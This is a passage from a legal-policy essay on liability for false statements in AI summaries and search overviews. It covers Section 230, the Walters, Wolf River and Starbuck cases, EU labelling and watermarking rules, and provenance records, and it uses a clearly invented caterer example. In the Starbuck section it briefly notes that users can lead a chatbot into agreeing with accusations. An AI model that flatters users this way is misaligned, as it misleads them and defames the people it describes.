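The judges also gave an example that closely resembles a faulty AI rewrite. An operator who corrects a user's spelling keeps the protection, but one who deletes "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork loses it, because the deletion creates the libel.

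### The snippet about Colin O'Kroley

Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found a snippet that read "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N . . . Colin O'Kroley v Pringle". He had never been involved in such a case. The snippet came from the Texas Advance Sheet, a service that summarises court opinions. It had listed his lawsuit directly after someone else's indecency case, and anyone who opened the page could see that the two were separate. O'Kroley, who had no lawyer, sued Google and others for $19.2 trillion.

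The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for Google in July 2016. Judge Sutton (2016), in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc*, reasoned in three steps:

1. O'Kroley's claims treated Google as the publisher of text that someone else had created.
2. Google's software had removed spaces and changed the font, and Google had left the result up after O'Kroley complained. These were a publisher's ordinary editorial functions, which Section 230 protects.
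3. Google had not materially contributed to the false impression. O'Kroley blamed the ellipsis between the crime and his name, but it was already in the Texas Advance Sheet's preview.

In *Search Engine Snippets Protected By Section 230*, the law professor Goldman (2016) was surprised that the court published such a short opinion. Publication made the opinion a precedent.

The third step leaves a gap, because Sutton did not say what would have happened if Google had added the ellipsis. If Google's software cuts "Council auditors are examining whether" from the snippet about Dorrin Foods, the effect is the same as deleting "not" from the message about the artwork. Google could reply that ordinary search engines cut text to fit a screen, and that the imagined editor deleted the word on purpose. Sutton's opinion supports the first half of that reply, since it treats ordinary search engine functions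 as less than developing content. But readers of the snippet see the same false accusation whether or not anyone intended it.

### Does the protection cover a sentence that no source contains?

Google has a reasonable argument from the wording of the statute. Section 230 covers providers of software that can "digest", "reorganize" or "translate" content, and digesting and translating both produce new wording. If new wording alone made a service responsible, a website with automatic translation would be liable for every libel its users wrote in another language, which Congress can hardly have intended.

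O'Kroley's case helps Google too. Nobody had accused him of indecency, and the false impression came only from the way two entries appeared together. Google could argue that an AI Overview also brings together other people's material, though from more pages.

Claimants reply that Section 230 protects only information provided by another person, and an invented accusation has no other provider. When an overview includes a claim that a state attorney general is suing a company, and none of its sources contains that claim, neither the attorney general nor the journalists supplied it. This argument fits translation well. A faithful translation passes on what the originator wrote, but when Meta's software turned a message from the chief minister of Karnataka into an announcement of his own death, nobody had provided that information. In O'Kroley's case, by contrast, the words and even the gap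 between them came from the page.

Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, when he suggested that AI can generate content that goes beyond digesting what others wrote, and that Section 230 would not protect it. His remark has no legal force, and the Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, also discusses why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

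That goes further than the argument requires. The claimants seem right about invented accusations, because it is hard to name anyone else who provided them. But if an overview accurately reports that "some forum users complain of being billed twice", the forum users did provide the information, and Google's argument about digesting is much stronger. On this reading, comparing an overview with its sources, as Xu and colleagues did, would also show roughly where Section 230's protection ends. The Munich court was stricter, holding Google responsible even for accusations that may have come from customer reviews.

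### How much fault a claimant must prove

A claimant who gets past Section 230 still has to prove fault, because the Supreme Court has interpreted the First Amendment to limit defamation law. In *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) expect that if Congress repealed the statute, the First Amendment would still block some claims over other people's content, but probably fewer than Section 230 blocks now.

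The level of fault a claimant must prove depends on whether the claimant is a public figure. A private person or business must usually prove negligence, meaning that a reasonably careful publisher would not have made the mistake. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Despite the name, actual malice does not require ill will. The public figure must prove it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require.

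A public figure who sues a company for defamation must show that the people responsible for the publication knew the statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true. A newspaper has a reporter and an editor whose notes and e-mails may reveal what they believed. Nobody at Google reads an AI overview before the searcher does. A public figure will therefore find it very hard to prove actual malice the first time a false statement appears, unless someone deliberately built the system to produce it.

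Negligence is easier to apply because courts can ask how carefully a company designed, tested and monitored its product. A single mistake is not enough to prove negligence, just as American law does not treat every error a newspaper prints as negligent.

### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

Mark Walters, a radio host and commentator on gun rights, sued OpenAI over one ChatGPT conversation. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist researching a lawsuit that involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, recounts that after several failed attempts ChatGPT invented a summary in which Walters, who was not a party to the lawsuit, was accused of embezzlement.

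Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, without a trial, on three separate grounds.

On defamatory meaning, Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed, in addition to OpenAI's general warnings about errors. Riehl also already knew about the real lawsuit. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) notes that he established within an hour and a half that the summary was untrue.

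Walters's lawyer argued that OpenAI was at fault because a careful person would not release a system that makes up falsehoods about people. Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent simply because it knows it can make mistakes, the ABA Journal reports. She relied on unrebutted testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing errors. OpenAI had also argued, in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), that Walters was a nationally known public figure. If so, he would have needed to prove actual malice, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

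**Damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The law firm Benesch reads the decision as an early sign that courts are sceptical of such claims, but a trial court made it on facts unusually favourable to the defendant. A person who searches for a caterer on Google gets no message that the software could not open its sources. The links suggest that Google has consulted the pages and that they support the answer. Riehl also knew the facts already, and a person searching Google is less likely to know them.

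The ruling on negligence may not carry over either. ChatGPT had no access to the complaint it was supposed to summarise, so it could not check its answer against it. The system behind an overview does have web pages to check, and a claimant could argue that a careful company would have software compare the answer with them before displaying an accusation. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, calls Walters's case "bogus" but warns that looking to industry standards raises expensive questions, such as which companies make up the industry and whether one should have adopted a better method that others had not. In a stronger case, expert witnesses would argue about those questions.

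### The attorney general's lawsuit that never happened

Wolf River Electric, which sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota, probably has a stronger case. In its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the company says its employees discovered a false Google overview in September 2024. It stated that the Minnesota attorney general was suing Wolf River over deceptive sales practices and hidden fees. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River.

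The overview cited four sources. The complaint compares each with Google's claims.

| Cited source | What Wolf River says about it |
|---|---|
| *Minnesota Star Tribune* article on hidden fees for solar panels | Does not report any lawsuit by the attorney general against Wolf River |
| A customer's review on Angie's List | Not a news report, and contains nothing about such a lawsuit |
| The attorney general's own announcement from April 2022 | Lists ten parties and never mentions Wolf River |
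| KROC News article on the same lawsuit | Names the companies and lenders involved and never mentions Wolf River |

The complaint states that the last two sources never mention Wolf River, but does not make this claim about the first two. Google's system may therefore have combined criticism of Wolf River with a lawsuit against other firms. If so, parts of the overview may reflect what real customers wrote, and Google could defend those parts as true. It would still have to answer for the invented lawsuit, the most damaging claim because it suggests that a public authority found customers' complaints serious enough to act on.

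Google's later answers repeated the error in other forms. One placed the lawsuit in 2022, and another counted Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although it does not lend money. Google also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" to people who typed the company's name.

According to the complaint, a customer ended a $150,000 contract with Wolf River in March 2025 because of what Google had displayed, even though Wolf River's chief executive told the customer it was false. Walters had no comparable evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* describes the case as much stronger than earlier ones because of such losses and because the company does not appear to be a public figure. If Wolf River is not a public figure, it would need to prove only negligence, at least for its actual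 losses.

The company puts those losses at $24.7 million for 2024 alone, and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Such sums will be much harder to prove than the loss of one contract, because some customers may have left over the reviews, the newspaper article or another firm's cheaper price.

So far the courts have decided only where the case should be heard. Google moved it from a Minnesota state court to a federal court on 9 June 2025. On 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back because Google had acted too late. A letter that came with the complaint on 14 March 2025 stated the $24.7 million loss, so Google had 30 days from then to move the case, but it took 87. Bryan did not decide whether Google was negligent or whether Section 230 applies, and there appears to be no later ruling on either question.

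### What the Delaware judge decided in Starbuck's case

The 22 statements in Starbuck's lawsuit include claims that he had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg. All of them came after February 2024, when Google combined Bard, its earlier chatbot, with Gemini. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard, but Starbuck uses Bard's alleged falsehoods only as evidence that Google knew of a problem. He had brought a similar case against Meta in 2025 but later dropped it.

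Google asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, had not alleged facts that showed actual malice, and had not described any damage. Judge Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026.

Her decision is narrow because, in Delaware, a claim survives at this stage if the claimant could conceivably win, which Adams describes as a test of possibility rather than probability. On damage, Google relied on the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where courts do not presume that a false statement caused harm. Adams held that his alleged emotional distress was enough even under that law. Starbuck says he fears that someone who believes the accusations will attack him or his family.

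Adams declined to consider Google's warnings about AI errors because the complaint did not establish their wording or who saw them. She also refused to follow the Georgia decision, which came after both sides had gathered evidence. Under Delaware law, a claimant does not have to prove that a reader believed the false statement.

Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion only, that an AI answer can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on the point. Her opinion does not discuss Section 230. Surviving a motion to dismiss is also not a reliable sign of who will win. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI lost the same kind of motion in Walters's case, then won once the judge had seen the evidence.

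To show actual malice, Starbuck relies partly on an alleged statement by Google's AI that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams allowed this theory for now, while conceding that it was "sensational". *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) takes up the same theory. A chatbot's statement is very weak evidence of what Google's engineers intended, because the model may have no information about why they made their choices, and a user can often lead a chatbot into agreeing with an accusation. Internal e-mails and test results would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

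### Does an ignored warning amount to knowledge?

Starbuck's better argument is that Google knew because he had told it. He posted complaints about Bard on X in December 2023 and February 2024, tagging senior Google staff. An employee corresponded with him but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had submitted her resignation. His two letters to Google's legal department followed in summer 2025, before any of the 22 statements.

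A warning that a claim is false matters more for AI answers than for newspaper articles. Courts judge a newspaper's state of mind when it publishes, so a complaint about an article usually arrives too late to prove what the editor knew. An AI system produces a new answer for each reader. If Google learned from a warning on Monday that a claim was false and its system repeated the claim on Friday, Google already knew the claim was false when it published Friday's answer.

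But a warning does not by itself prove that Google knew. American courts have long accepted that a journalist need not believe every denial, because guilty people deny things too. A letter stating that Google's AI tells lies about Starbuck would not identify any particular falsehood. Even from a precise letter about an invented conviction, Google would not learn that its system would next invent a shooting. Adams did not have the letters, so whether they covered the statements in the lawsuit could be treated only as a possibility.

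The warning must also reach the right people. Google argued that its legal department does not run its AI tools. Adams was unwilling to assume that, since many people manage such products and the lawyers might help police what the AI writes. Starbuck will eventually have to prove which people at Google knew what.

A notice with proof attached would be harder to dismiss. If Dorrin Foods sent Google the hygiene report that names Dorrin Farm Foods, and the false sentence kept appearing for months, Google could hardly say it had no reason to doubt the sentence. As a private business, Dorrin Foods would only have to prove negligence, not knowledge, and ignoring such a letter is good evidence of negligence.

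Google might try to fix the error and fail, since a model can repeat the same accusation in different words. It would then be hard to call the company reckless. Goldman reads the Georgia decision as implying that taking steps to prevent invented answers rules out actual malice altogether. That seems too generous, because a company can work hard to reduce errors in general and still ignore a letter that proves a specific one.

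None of this would matter if Section 230 applied. Google had left O'Kroley's search result online after he complained, and it won anyway.

### Section 230 and early appeals

If Google relies on Section 230 and a judge rejects the defence, it may have to go through a trial before it can appeal. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) establishes this for federal courts in the western states. The case comes from thousands of lawsuits alleging that social media harmed young people. A judge had let many of the claims proceed despite Section 230, and Meta appealed immediately.

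In US federal courts, a party normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. Immunity from suit, a right not to face the case at all, is an exception because a trial would destroy that right before an appeal could protect it. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability. An appeal after trial can still correct a judge's error in rejecting that defence. The court therefore dismissed Meta's appeal without deciding whether Section 230 covered the claims.

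Meta pointed out that under the statute "no cause of action may be brought" against a protected service, which sounds like a ban on the lawsuit itself. The judges thought these words might instead cover claims for injunctions, which some people would not call liability. They admitted that their own court had sometimes called Section 230 an immunity from suit, but said it had never had to decide the point. The only other appeals court to address it directly, the Tenth Circuit, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

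Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) rejects this explanation of the earlier rulings. EFF, a digital rights group, calls the outcome absurd and contrary to the statute's text and purpose. Legal costs are a real concern for a small forum, which may delete a lawful post rather than pay lawyers through a trial it would eventually win. But judges can still dismiss a claim at the start, and a defendant can ask permission to appeal early. Meta asked in one group of cases, and the trial judge refused.

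Google can afford a trial, so the ruling affects it mainly by giving claimants more time to obtain evidence. A claimant who defeats the defence at the outset can demand Google's logs and internal messages without waiting for an appeal. But the ruling does not bind the state courts hearing the Wolf River and Starbuck cases, so it would matter more for claims in federal courts, such as James Keene's.

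### England, Australia and Canada

In other common-law countries, a claimant usually does not have to prove that the publisher was at fault. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the American actual malice rule in 1995. Companies such as Google have therefore mainly argued that they did not publish the disputed words, and courts have reached different conclusions.

| Case | What Google displayed | Outcome |
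|---|---|---|
| *Metropolitan International Schools* (England, 2009) | A snippet that repeated a forum's claim that a firm's training courses were a scam | Google did not publish the snippet |
| *Duffy* (South Australia, 2015, upheld in 2017) | Search results with accusations that a researcher had stalked psychics | Google was liable for failing to remove them within a reasonable time after she complained, and had to pay A$100,000 plus interest |
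| *Defteros* (High Court of Australia, 2022) | A link to a newspaper article about criminal charges against a lawyer, which prosecutors later dropped | Google did not publish the article by linking to it |
| *MacIsaac* (Canada, pending) | An AI Overview that falsely described the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender | No judgment appears to exist yet |

In the English case, Mr Justice Eady reasoned mainly that nobody at Google takes part when software produces a snippet, and that a snippet merely points the searcher to a page they can choose to open. The first reason would also cover an AI Overview, which software also produces, but the second would not, because people can use an overview's answer without opening anything. Eady also doubted that a complaint made Google a publisher, because Google could block particular pages but the same words might reappear at another address.

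The South Australian courts did not accept that automation freed Google from responsibility, because Google had designed its software to select and display those words. Their approach resembles the Munich court's, except that in South Australia Google's liability clearly depended on notice. Someone falsely described in an overview could use this decision fairly easily, since Google has even more influence over a sentence its model writes than over one its software copies.

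Google won *Defteros*, but the decision helps it less than the outcome suggests. George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, objected to the newspaper article, not to the wording of the search result. Five of the seven judges held that a search result of this kind only refers people to something published elsewhere. When the overview itself contains the accusation, a reader sees it before clicking a link.

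MacIsaac's case could test these arguments in Canada. In December 2025 a First Nation near Halifax cancelled one of his concerts after people there read the overview, which had apparently confused him with another man. The Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2011 that linking to a page does not by itself count as publishing it, but the accusation was in Google's own text, so that decision does not give Google an obvious defence. If the court hearing MacIsaac's case treats Google as the publisher of that text, he will not have to prove that anyone at the company knew it was false.

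## What can labels and provenance records show?

Labels on rewritten messages mostly show that a machine was involved, and links show where the material supposedly came from. Hardly any intermediaries show what they changed. EU law has required visible labels on some AI-written text since 2 August 2026. Since 2 December, it has also required the providers of older AI systems to mark generated text in a machine-readable form. Neither rule requires a record of how a rewrite differs from its source. Such a record is technically possible and would help to settle who introduced an error, but even a perfect record would not guarantee that a summary is true.

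### Authorship, source and changes

A reader might want to know whether a machine wrote a text, which source it came from and what the machine changed. Intermediaries provide some of this information.

| Rewrite | Did a machine write it? | Which source? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search snippet | No label | Site name and link | An ellipsis marks a cut but not the missing words |
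| AI-written headline in Google's Search test | No label | Site name and link | Not shown |
| Apple's news summary | "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" | The news app's name and logo | Not shown |
| AI Overview | The name "AI Overview" | Links near the text | Not shown |

A misleading text can have a correct label and source. If a phone displays the misleading summary "Dorrin Foods admits fault over school meal bills" with Apple's caption and the *Harwick Courier*'s name, both are accurate. Such labels tend to make readers doubt true and false messages alike, and a link does not guarantee that the linked page supports the text.

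An intermediary would have to put the old wording beside the new to show what it changed. Tracked changes like those in a word processor would work for a headline that lost a few words, but not for an AI Overview, where nearly every word is new. For an overview, a reader would need to see the source passage for each sentence.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has separate rules for providers and deployers, though one company can be both. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes.

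Providers must mark generated text so that software can recognise it as artificial, and must provide a way to detect it. The mark need not be visible to readers. The rule exempts systems that only help with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat spelling corrections and translations as exempt, but not summaries or paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Software that only reproduces or arranges existing content is outside the rule altogether.

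The exemption for translations is hard to justify in cases such as Meta's, where a translation error produced a false report that Karnataka's chief minister had died. But a provider cannot know in advance which translations will be wrong, so it would have to mark all of them or none.

Deployers must visibly disclose to readers when AI generated or manipulated a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission says these include local matters, and gives the example of an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. Readers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, so a sentence in the terms of use is not enough.

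A deployer can leave out the label if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The review must include fact-checking. A spelling check does not count, and neither does review by a second AI system. The person or organisation with editorial responsibility must also have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and their contact details must be easy to find.

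If someone uses AI to reword a text after an editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies to the result. An editor's approval of the *Courier*'s article therefore does not cover a headline that Google's model writes for it later. Google could claim the exception only if it had people check its headlines and accepted editorial responsibility for them. That would be hard to reconcile with its argument in Munich that its overviews were not its own statements.

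The Act does not require providers to keep a full history of where a text came from and how it changed. The Commission also says that a label should not influence decisions about whether the content is illegal, so an overview can be defamatory even if it is correctly labelled.

### Dates and the code of practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. AI Overviews and Apple's summaries both existed before August, so the later deadline applied to them, and it has now passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible for AI systems built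 into very large search engines.

The Act leaves the technical details to a voluntary code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), the experts who led the drafting, has one section on marking by providers and another on labelling by deployers. The European Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that companies can use the code to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate.

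The law firm Orrick compares the Act, the guidelines and the code clause by clause in Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Under the code, what a provider has to do depends on the kind of text:

| Kind of text | Marking under the code |
|---|---|
| Text in a structured file, such as a PDF, Word document or HTML file | Digitally signed data attached to the file, plus a watermark |
| Free-form text, such as words in a chat or on a website | A watermark only |
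| Text under 200 tokens (words or parts of words) | None |

An AI Overview could fit either of the first two rows, because a results page is an HTML file and the overview is text on a website. It would need signed data only if it were classed as a structured file.

Deployers who sign the code can use a set of EU icons, including ones labelled "AI generated" and "AI modified". The "modified" icon indicates that a person wrote the original text, but not which words changed. The code's drafters plan an interactive layer that could add provenance data to the icons.

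### Headlines, phone summaries and overviews

If Google showed European readers of Discover the AI-written headline "Dorrin Foods Overcharged Schools", the headline would probably need a visible label. It is available to many unrelated readers, it makes a factual claim, and possible overcharging of public schools is a matter of public interest. The Commission excludes short texts that communicate no real knowledge, opinion or fact, but this headline communicates an accusation.

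It is less clear whether the headline also needs an invisible mark. The Commission exempts short strings such as single words and image captions, and a headline is about as long as a caption. But the Commission presents the exemption as a way to exclude content that people are not meant to interpret or act on, and people do interpret headlines. In any case, four words are too few to mark under the code.

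A headline made only by deleting words is harder still. When Google cut The Verge's review to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", every remaining word came from the original. An AI system that removes the reviewer's verdict has probably altered the meaning substantially, though Google could argue that it only reproduced existing content. An ordinary program that cuts a snippet to fit a screen doesn't generate text, so the snippet "… the caterer Dorrin Foods overcharged three schools last year" needs no mark, even though a perfectly faithful AI summary of the same article does.

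Apple's notification summaries fall within the marking rule because the Commission lists summaries among the texts that must be marked. But they are far shorter than 200 tokens, so a provider that follows the code would not watermark them. The guidelines do not mention the 200-token threshold, so it is uncertain how an authority would treat a company that had not signed the code.

The duty to label published text probably does not apply to these summaries. The Commission's example of text outside the duty is a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see, and a summary on one person's lock screen is similar. The phone's owner might also count as the system's user, and the Act exempts personal use. Each copy is visible to only one person, though someone could object that the effect is much like publication if thousands of phones turn the same BBC alert into the same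 false line. If the duty does not apply, Apple's caption goes further than the disclosure rule requires.

The marking rule clearly applies to AI Overviews, because they are generated summaries. It is less clear whether the labelling rule applies, and the Commission's examples do not mention overviews. Anyone can enter the same search, which suggests that an overview is published. But an overview also resembles a chatbot's private answer, especially if Google's system writes a new one for each person. The case for calling it published is much stronger if Google stores an overview and shows it to everyone who makes the same search. Whether the labelling rule applies may make little practical difference, since Google already displays the name "AI Overview" above the text.

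### Why a headline cannot hold a watermark

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one common method, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the software nudges the model towards one half. Anyone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured halves. Ordinary text should contain about 50 per cent, with a typical deviation of

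√n / 2

words in a text of n words.

If the nudge raises the share to 70 per cent, a ten-word headline would have about seven favoured words instead of five. About 17 per cent of unmarked headlines would also have seven or more, so the count is almost no evidence of a watermark. A watermarked text of 200 words would have about 140 favoured words instead of 100. Unmarked texts of that length typically deviate from 100 by about seven, so an excess of 40 would almost never happen by chance.

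Summaries pose another difficulty because the software can only influence the model's choice of words where several would do, and a summary has to keep particular names, dates and numbers. Rewording the text also weakens the pattern.

The code allows providers to limit watermark detection for free-form text to verified experts, such as authorities, researchers, the media and fact-checkers, because detection is less reliable for such text. The *Courier* might therefore be able to test a suspicious overview while Dorrin Foods, the company it accuses, could not. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code also lets people export digitally signed, timestamped detection results, which could be useful evidence.

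Even a conclusive result would show only that a company's model had produced the words, not that the company had displayed them in a search result. Someone could ask the same model to write a false accusation and then pass it off as a search overview.

### How content credentials work

The best-known system for recording where a file came from is the work of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. Its records, called content credentials, are most common on images. A credential for an edited photograph works in four steps:

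1. The editing software lists what happened: which file it started from, which tool changed it, and what the tool did, such as cropping the picture or adding an AI-generated object.
2. The software calculates a hash of the image. A hash is a short code computed from data in such a way that even a tiny change produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one.
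3. The signer, often the company that makes the software, signs the list and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate links the key to the signer's name.
4. A viewer's software calculates the hash again and checks the signature. If both match, neither the image nor the list has changed since the signing.

The signature shows who vouched for the record, but not that the record is true. A signer could leave out an edit, and a photograph with flawless credentials could still have a false caption.

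Credentials are also easy to lose. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, discusses detection tools that would still work after someone has stripped this data from an image. IPTC says fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each AI provider's system to find out whether that system created it.

Plain text loses its credentials even more easily. If the *Courier* signed its article as a PDF, the record would be part of the file, but a parent who copied a sentence into a message would copy only the text. A search engine displays the headline as new text on its own page, and a phone does the same in an alert. Adding a single space also changes the hash. The *Courier*'s signature cannot apply to a new headline written by a model, because the *Courier* never signed those words.

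Developers have proposed several ways around this. One is to hide the record in characters that take up no space on the screen, so that it is copied along with the text. But many apps remove unusual characters, and a model that writes its own sentence from the article will not carry them over. Another is to have the service keep a log of what it generated, or a collection of hashes, so that people can look up a text later. Copying does not affect the log because it is stored separately from the text. The code encourages logging but does not accept it as a substitute for the required marks.

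A log seems the more promising approach for rewritten messages, because the intermediary has both the original and the new wording when it rewrites a message and can record them together before either changes.

### A record for one rewritten headline

The invented record below covers the headline that Google's model might write for the *Courier*'s article. No intermediary is known to publish a record like it.

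| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original headline | "Auditors look into school meal bills" |
| Source | The *Courier*'s article, retrieved on 4 March at 09:12 |
| Hash of the article's full text | 7c1e…b04f |
| System | Headline model, version 3.1, with the instructions it received |
| New headline | "Dorrin Foods Overcharged Schools" |
| Supporting passage | "Council auditors are examining whether the caterer Dorrin Foods overcharged three schools last year." |
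| Display | In a news feed from 09:15 to 17:40 on 4 March, to 6,200 people, without an AI label |
| Signature | The intermediary's, with a timestamp from an independent service |

The most useful entry in a provenance record is the supporting passage from the original message, and it has to include the whole sentence. If the software recorded only "Dorrin Foods overcharged three schools last year", the record would contain the same mistake it was supposed to expose.

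Suppose Dorrin Foods complains in April, after the *Courier* has updated its article. The intermediary might suggest that the earlier version contained the accusation. The *Courier* can check by calculating the hash of the March version in its archive. If it matches the hash in the record, the March version is the text the intermediary says it retrieved. Anyone can then read in it that the auditors were still examining the bills, which shows that the intermediary introduced the error. The *Courier* needs to have kept its copy, because nobody can turn a hash back into an article.

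A signed display record would also help Dorrin Foods by proving that the headline had appeared. The Munich publisher needed e-mails and a printout for such proof. These records could also show whether James Keene's overviews carried a warning and how many people received the statements about Robby Starbuck.

### What the record would leave unsettled

The record would not prove that the headline was faithful, because every entry in the table is correct and the headline still misrepresents the article. Someone has to compare the new text with the passage, and the signature only guarantees that they have the right texts to compare.

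The software might also choose the wrong passage. A program that fills in the supporting passage after the headline is finished could be misled by matching words, as the model in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment was. An empty entry would be more informative, because it would flag a claim for which the system found no support.

A record also wouldn't establish the facts. If the *Courier* itself had wrongly reported that Dorrin Foods overcharged schools, the record would show that the headline matched the article. That might help a court divide responsibility between the *Courier* and the intermediary, but it wouldn't establish whether the company had overcharged anyone. The record couldn't show that a customer left because of the headline, or that the intermediary had been careless, either.

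The intermediary writes and signs the record, so others have to trust it to log everything. An independent timestamp makes it hard to invent an entry months later, but does not stop the intermediary from leaving out an embarrassing headline. If the *Courier* signed its articles when it published them, comparing a signed article with the intermediary's record could at least confirm what the source contained.

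A merged answer needs more than one such record. In the invented example, where an overview attributed another firm's failed inspection to Dorrin Foods, each sentence would need a record of its sources and the passages used. The entry for the inspection would quote a report on Dorrin Farm Foods. A careful reader would notice the wrong name, but someone who checked only that the sentence had a source would miss it.

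Records also create a privacy problem. An overview's record might include the reader's search, which could concern an illness or a divorce, and a phone's summaries condense private messages as well as news. The phone could store the record of its summaries on the device and let the owner decide whether to release it. That would protect the reader, but Dorrin Foods would then depend on a stranger being willing to share what appeared on their screen.

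## Which rules could make intermediaries answer for their rewriting?

Even with a perfect record of a false overview, lawmakers would still have to decide who pays for the damage. They could make the operator liable as a publisher, only after a complaint, only for carelessness, or not at all. A duty to take reasonable care, which includes acting on specific complaints, seems the best of these for people and companies falsely accused in overviews. Regulators have moved faster than legislators, but mostly on behalf of publishers. The UK's competition authority has ordered Google to let websites keep their pages out of its AI answers, while the US Congress has passed none of the bills that would make AI companies liable.

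### One false overview under four rules

In the invented overview, the caterer Dorrin Foods is accused of overcharging three schools and failing a hygiene inspection. Auditors are still examining the bills, and a different firm, Dorrin Farm Foods, failed the inspection.

Suppose the overview first appears on 2 March. A week later a school reads about the inspection and cancels its contract, which costs Dorrin Foods £40,000 in profit. On 16 March the company sends the operator the inspection report, which names the other firm. The operator does nothing. On 13 April a second school reads the same claim and cancels too, costing Dorrin another £30,000.

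| Rule | Who bears the first loss (£40,000)? | Who bears the second loss (£30,000)? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability as publisher | Operator | Operator |
| Liability only after notice | Dorrin Foods | Operator |
| Reasonable care, if the operator skipped a worthwhile check | Operator | Operator |
| Reasonable care, if a good check missed the error | Dorrin Foods | Operator, because it ignored the letter |
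| Immunity | Dorrin Foods | Dorrin Foods |

The table is based on the assumption that Dorrin Foods can prove why the schools cancelled. Much of the American debate responds to Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (2023), an article on whether AI companies are liable for false statements about people. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh quotes a reply from Goldberg, an expert on the law of civil wrongs, who thinks many victims would struggle to prove their losses. A job applicant who can show that an employer turned them down because of an AI answer has a strong claim, but someone who only hears from a friend that a chatbot produces a falsehood about them, and does not know who else has read it, probably has a weak one.

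### Liability as publisher

In its strictest form, this rule makes the operator liable for the sentence about the inspection from 2 March, however careful the operator was. English law treats newspapers in roughly this way, and the Munich ruling on AI Overviews suggests a similar approach. American newspapers are liable only if they were at fault, so in the United States the rule would treat AI companies more harshly than the law treats the press.

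*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) recommends that US legislators adopt the Munich court's conclusion by statute instead of leaving the question to litigation. It also recommends extending doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance. That would help people whom defamation law does not cover, such as a parent who follows bad advice about a child's head injury.

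Strict liability is attractive because Dorrin Foods did nothing wrong, while the operator chose to run the system and earns money from it. It would also give the operator a reason to look for errors before anyone complained. But the operator would pay for every false accusation and gain very little when a true one steered a parent away from a bad caterer, so its cheapest option might be to withhold accusations whether or not they are true.

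In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) oppose strict liability partly because of how companies might respond to it. A company that cannot know in advance what its model will write about someone may build a system that produces only praise or avoids writing about people at all. Readers might then miss a true warning about a sexual predator.

### Liability only after notice

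Volokh calls one version of this rule "notice-and-blocking". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a blog version of part of the article, explains it through a man called R.R. An AI program had produced invented quotations about him and described a federal prosecution for which there was no record. Blocking the claims would take four steps:

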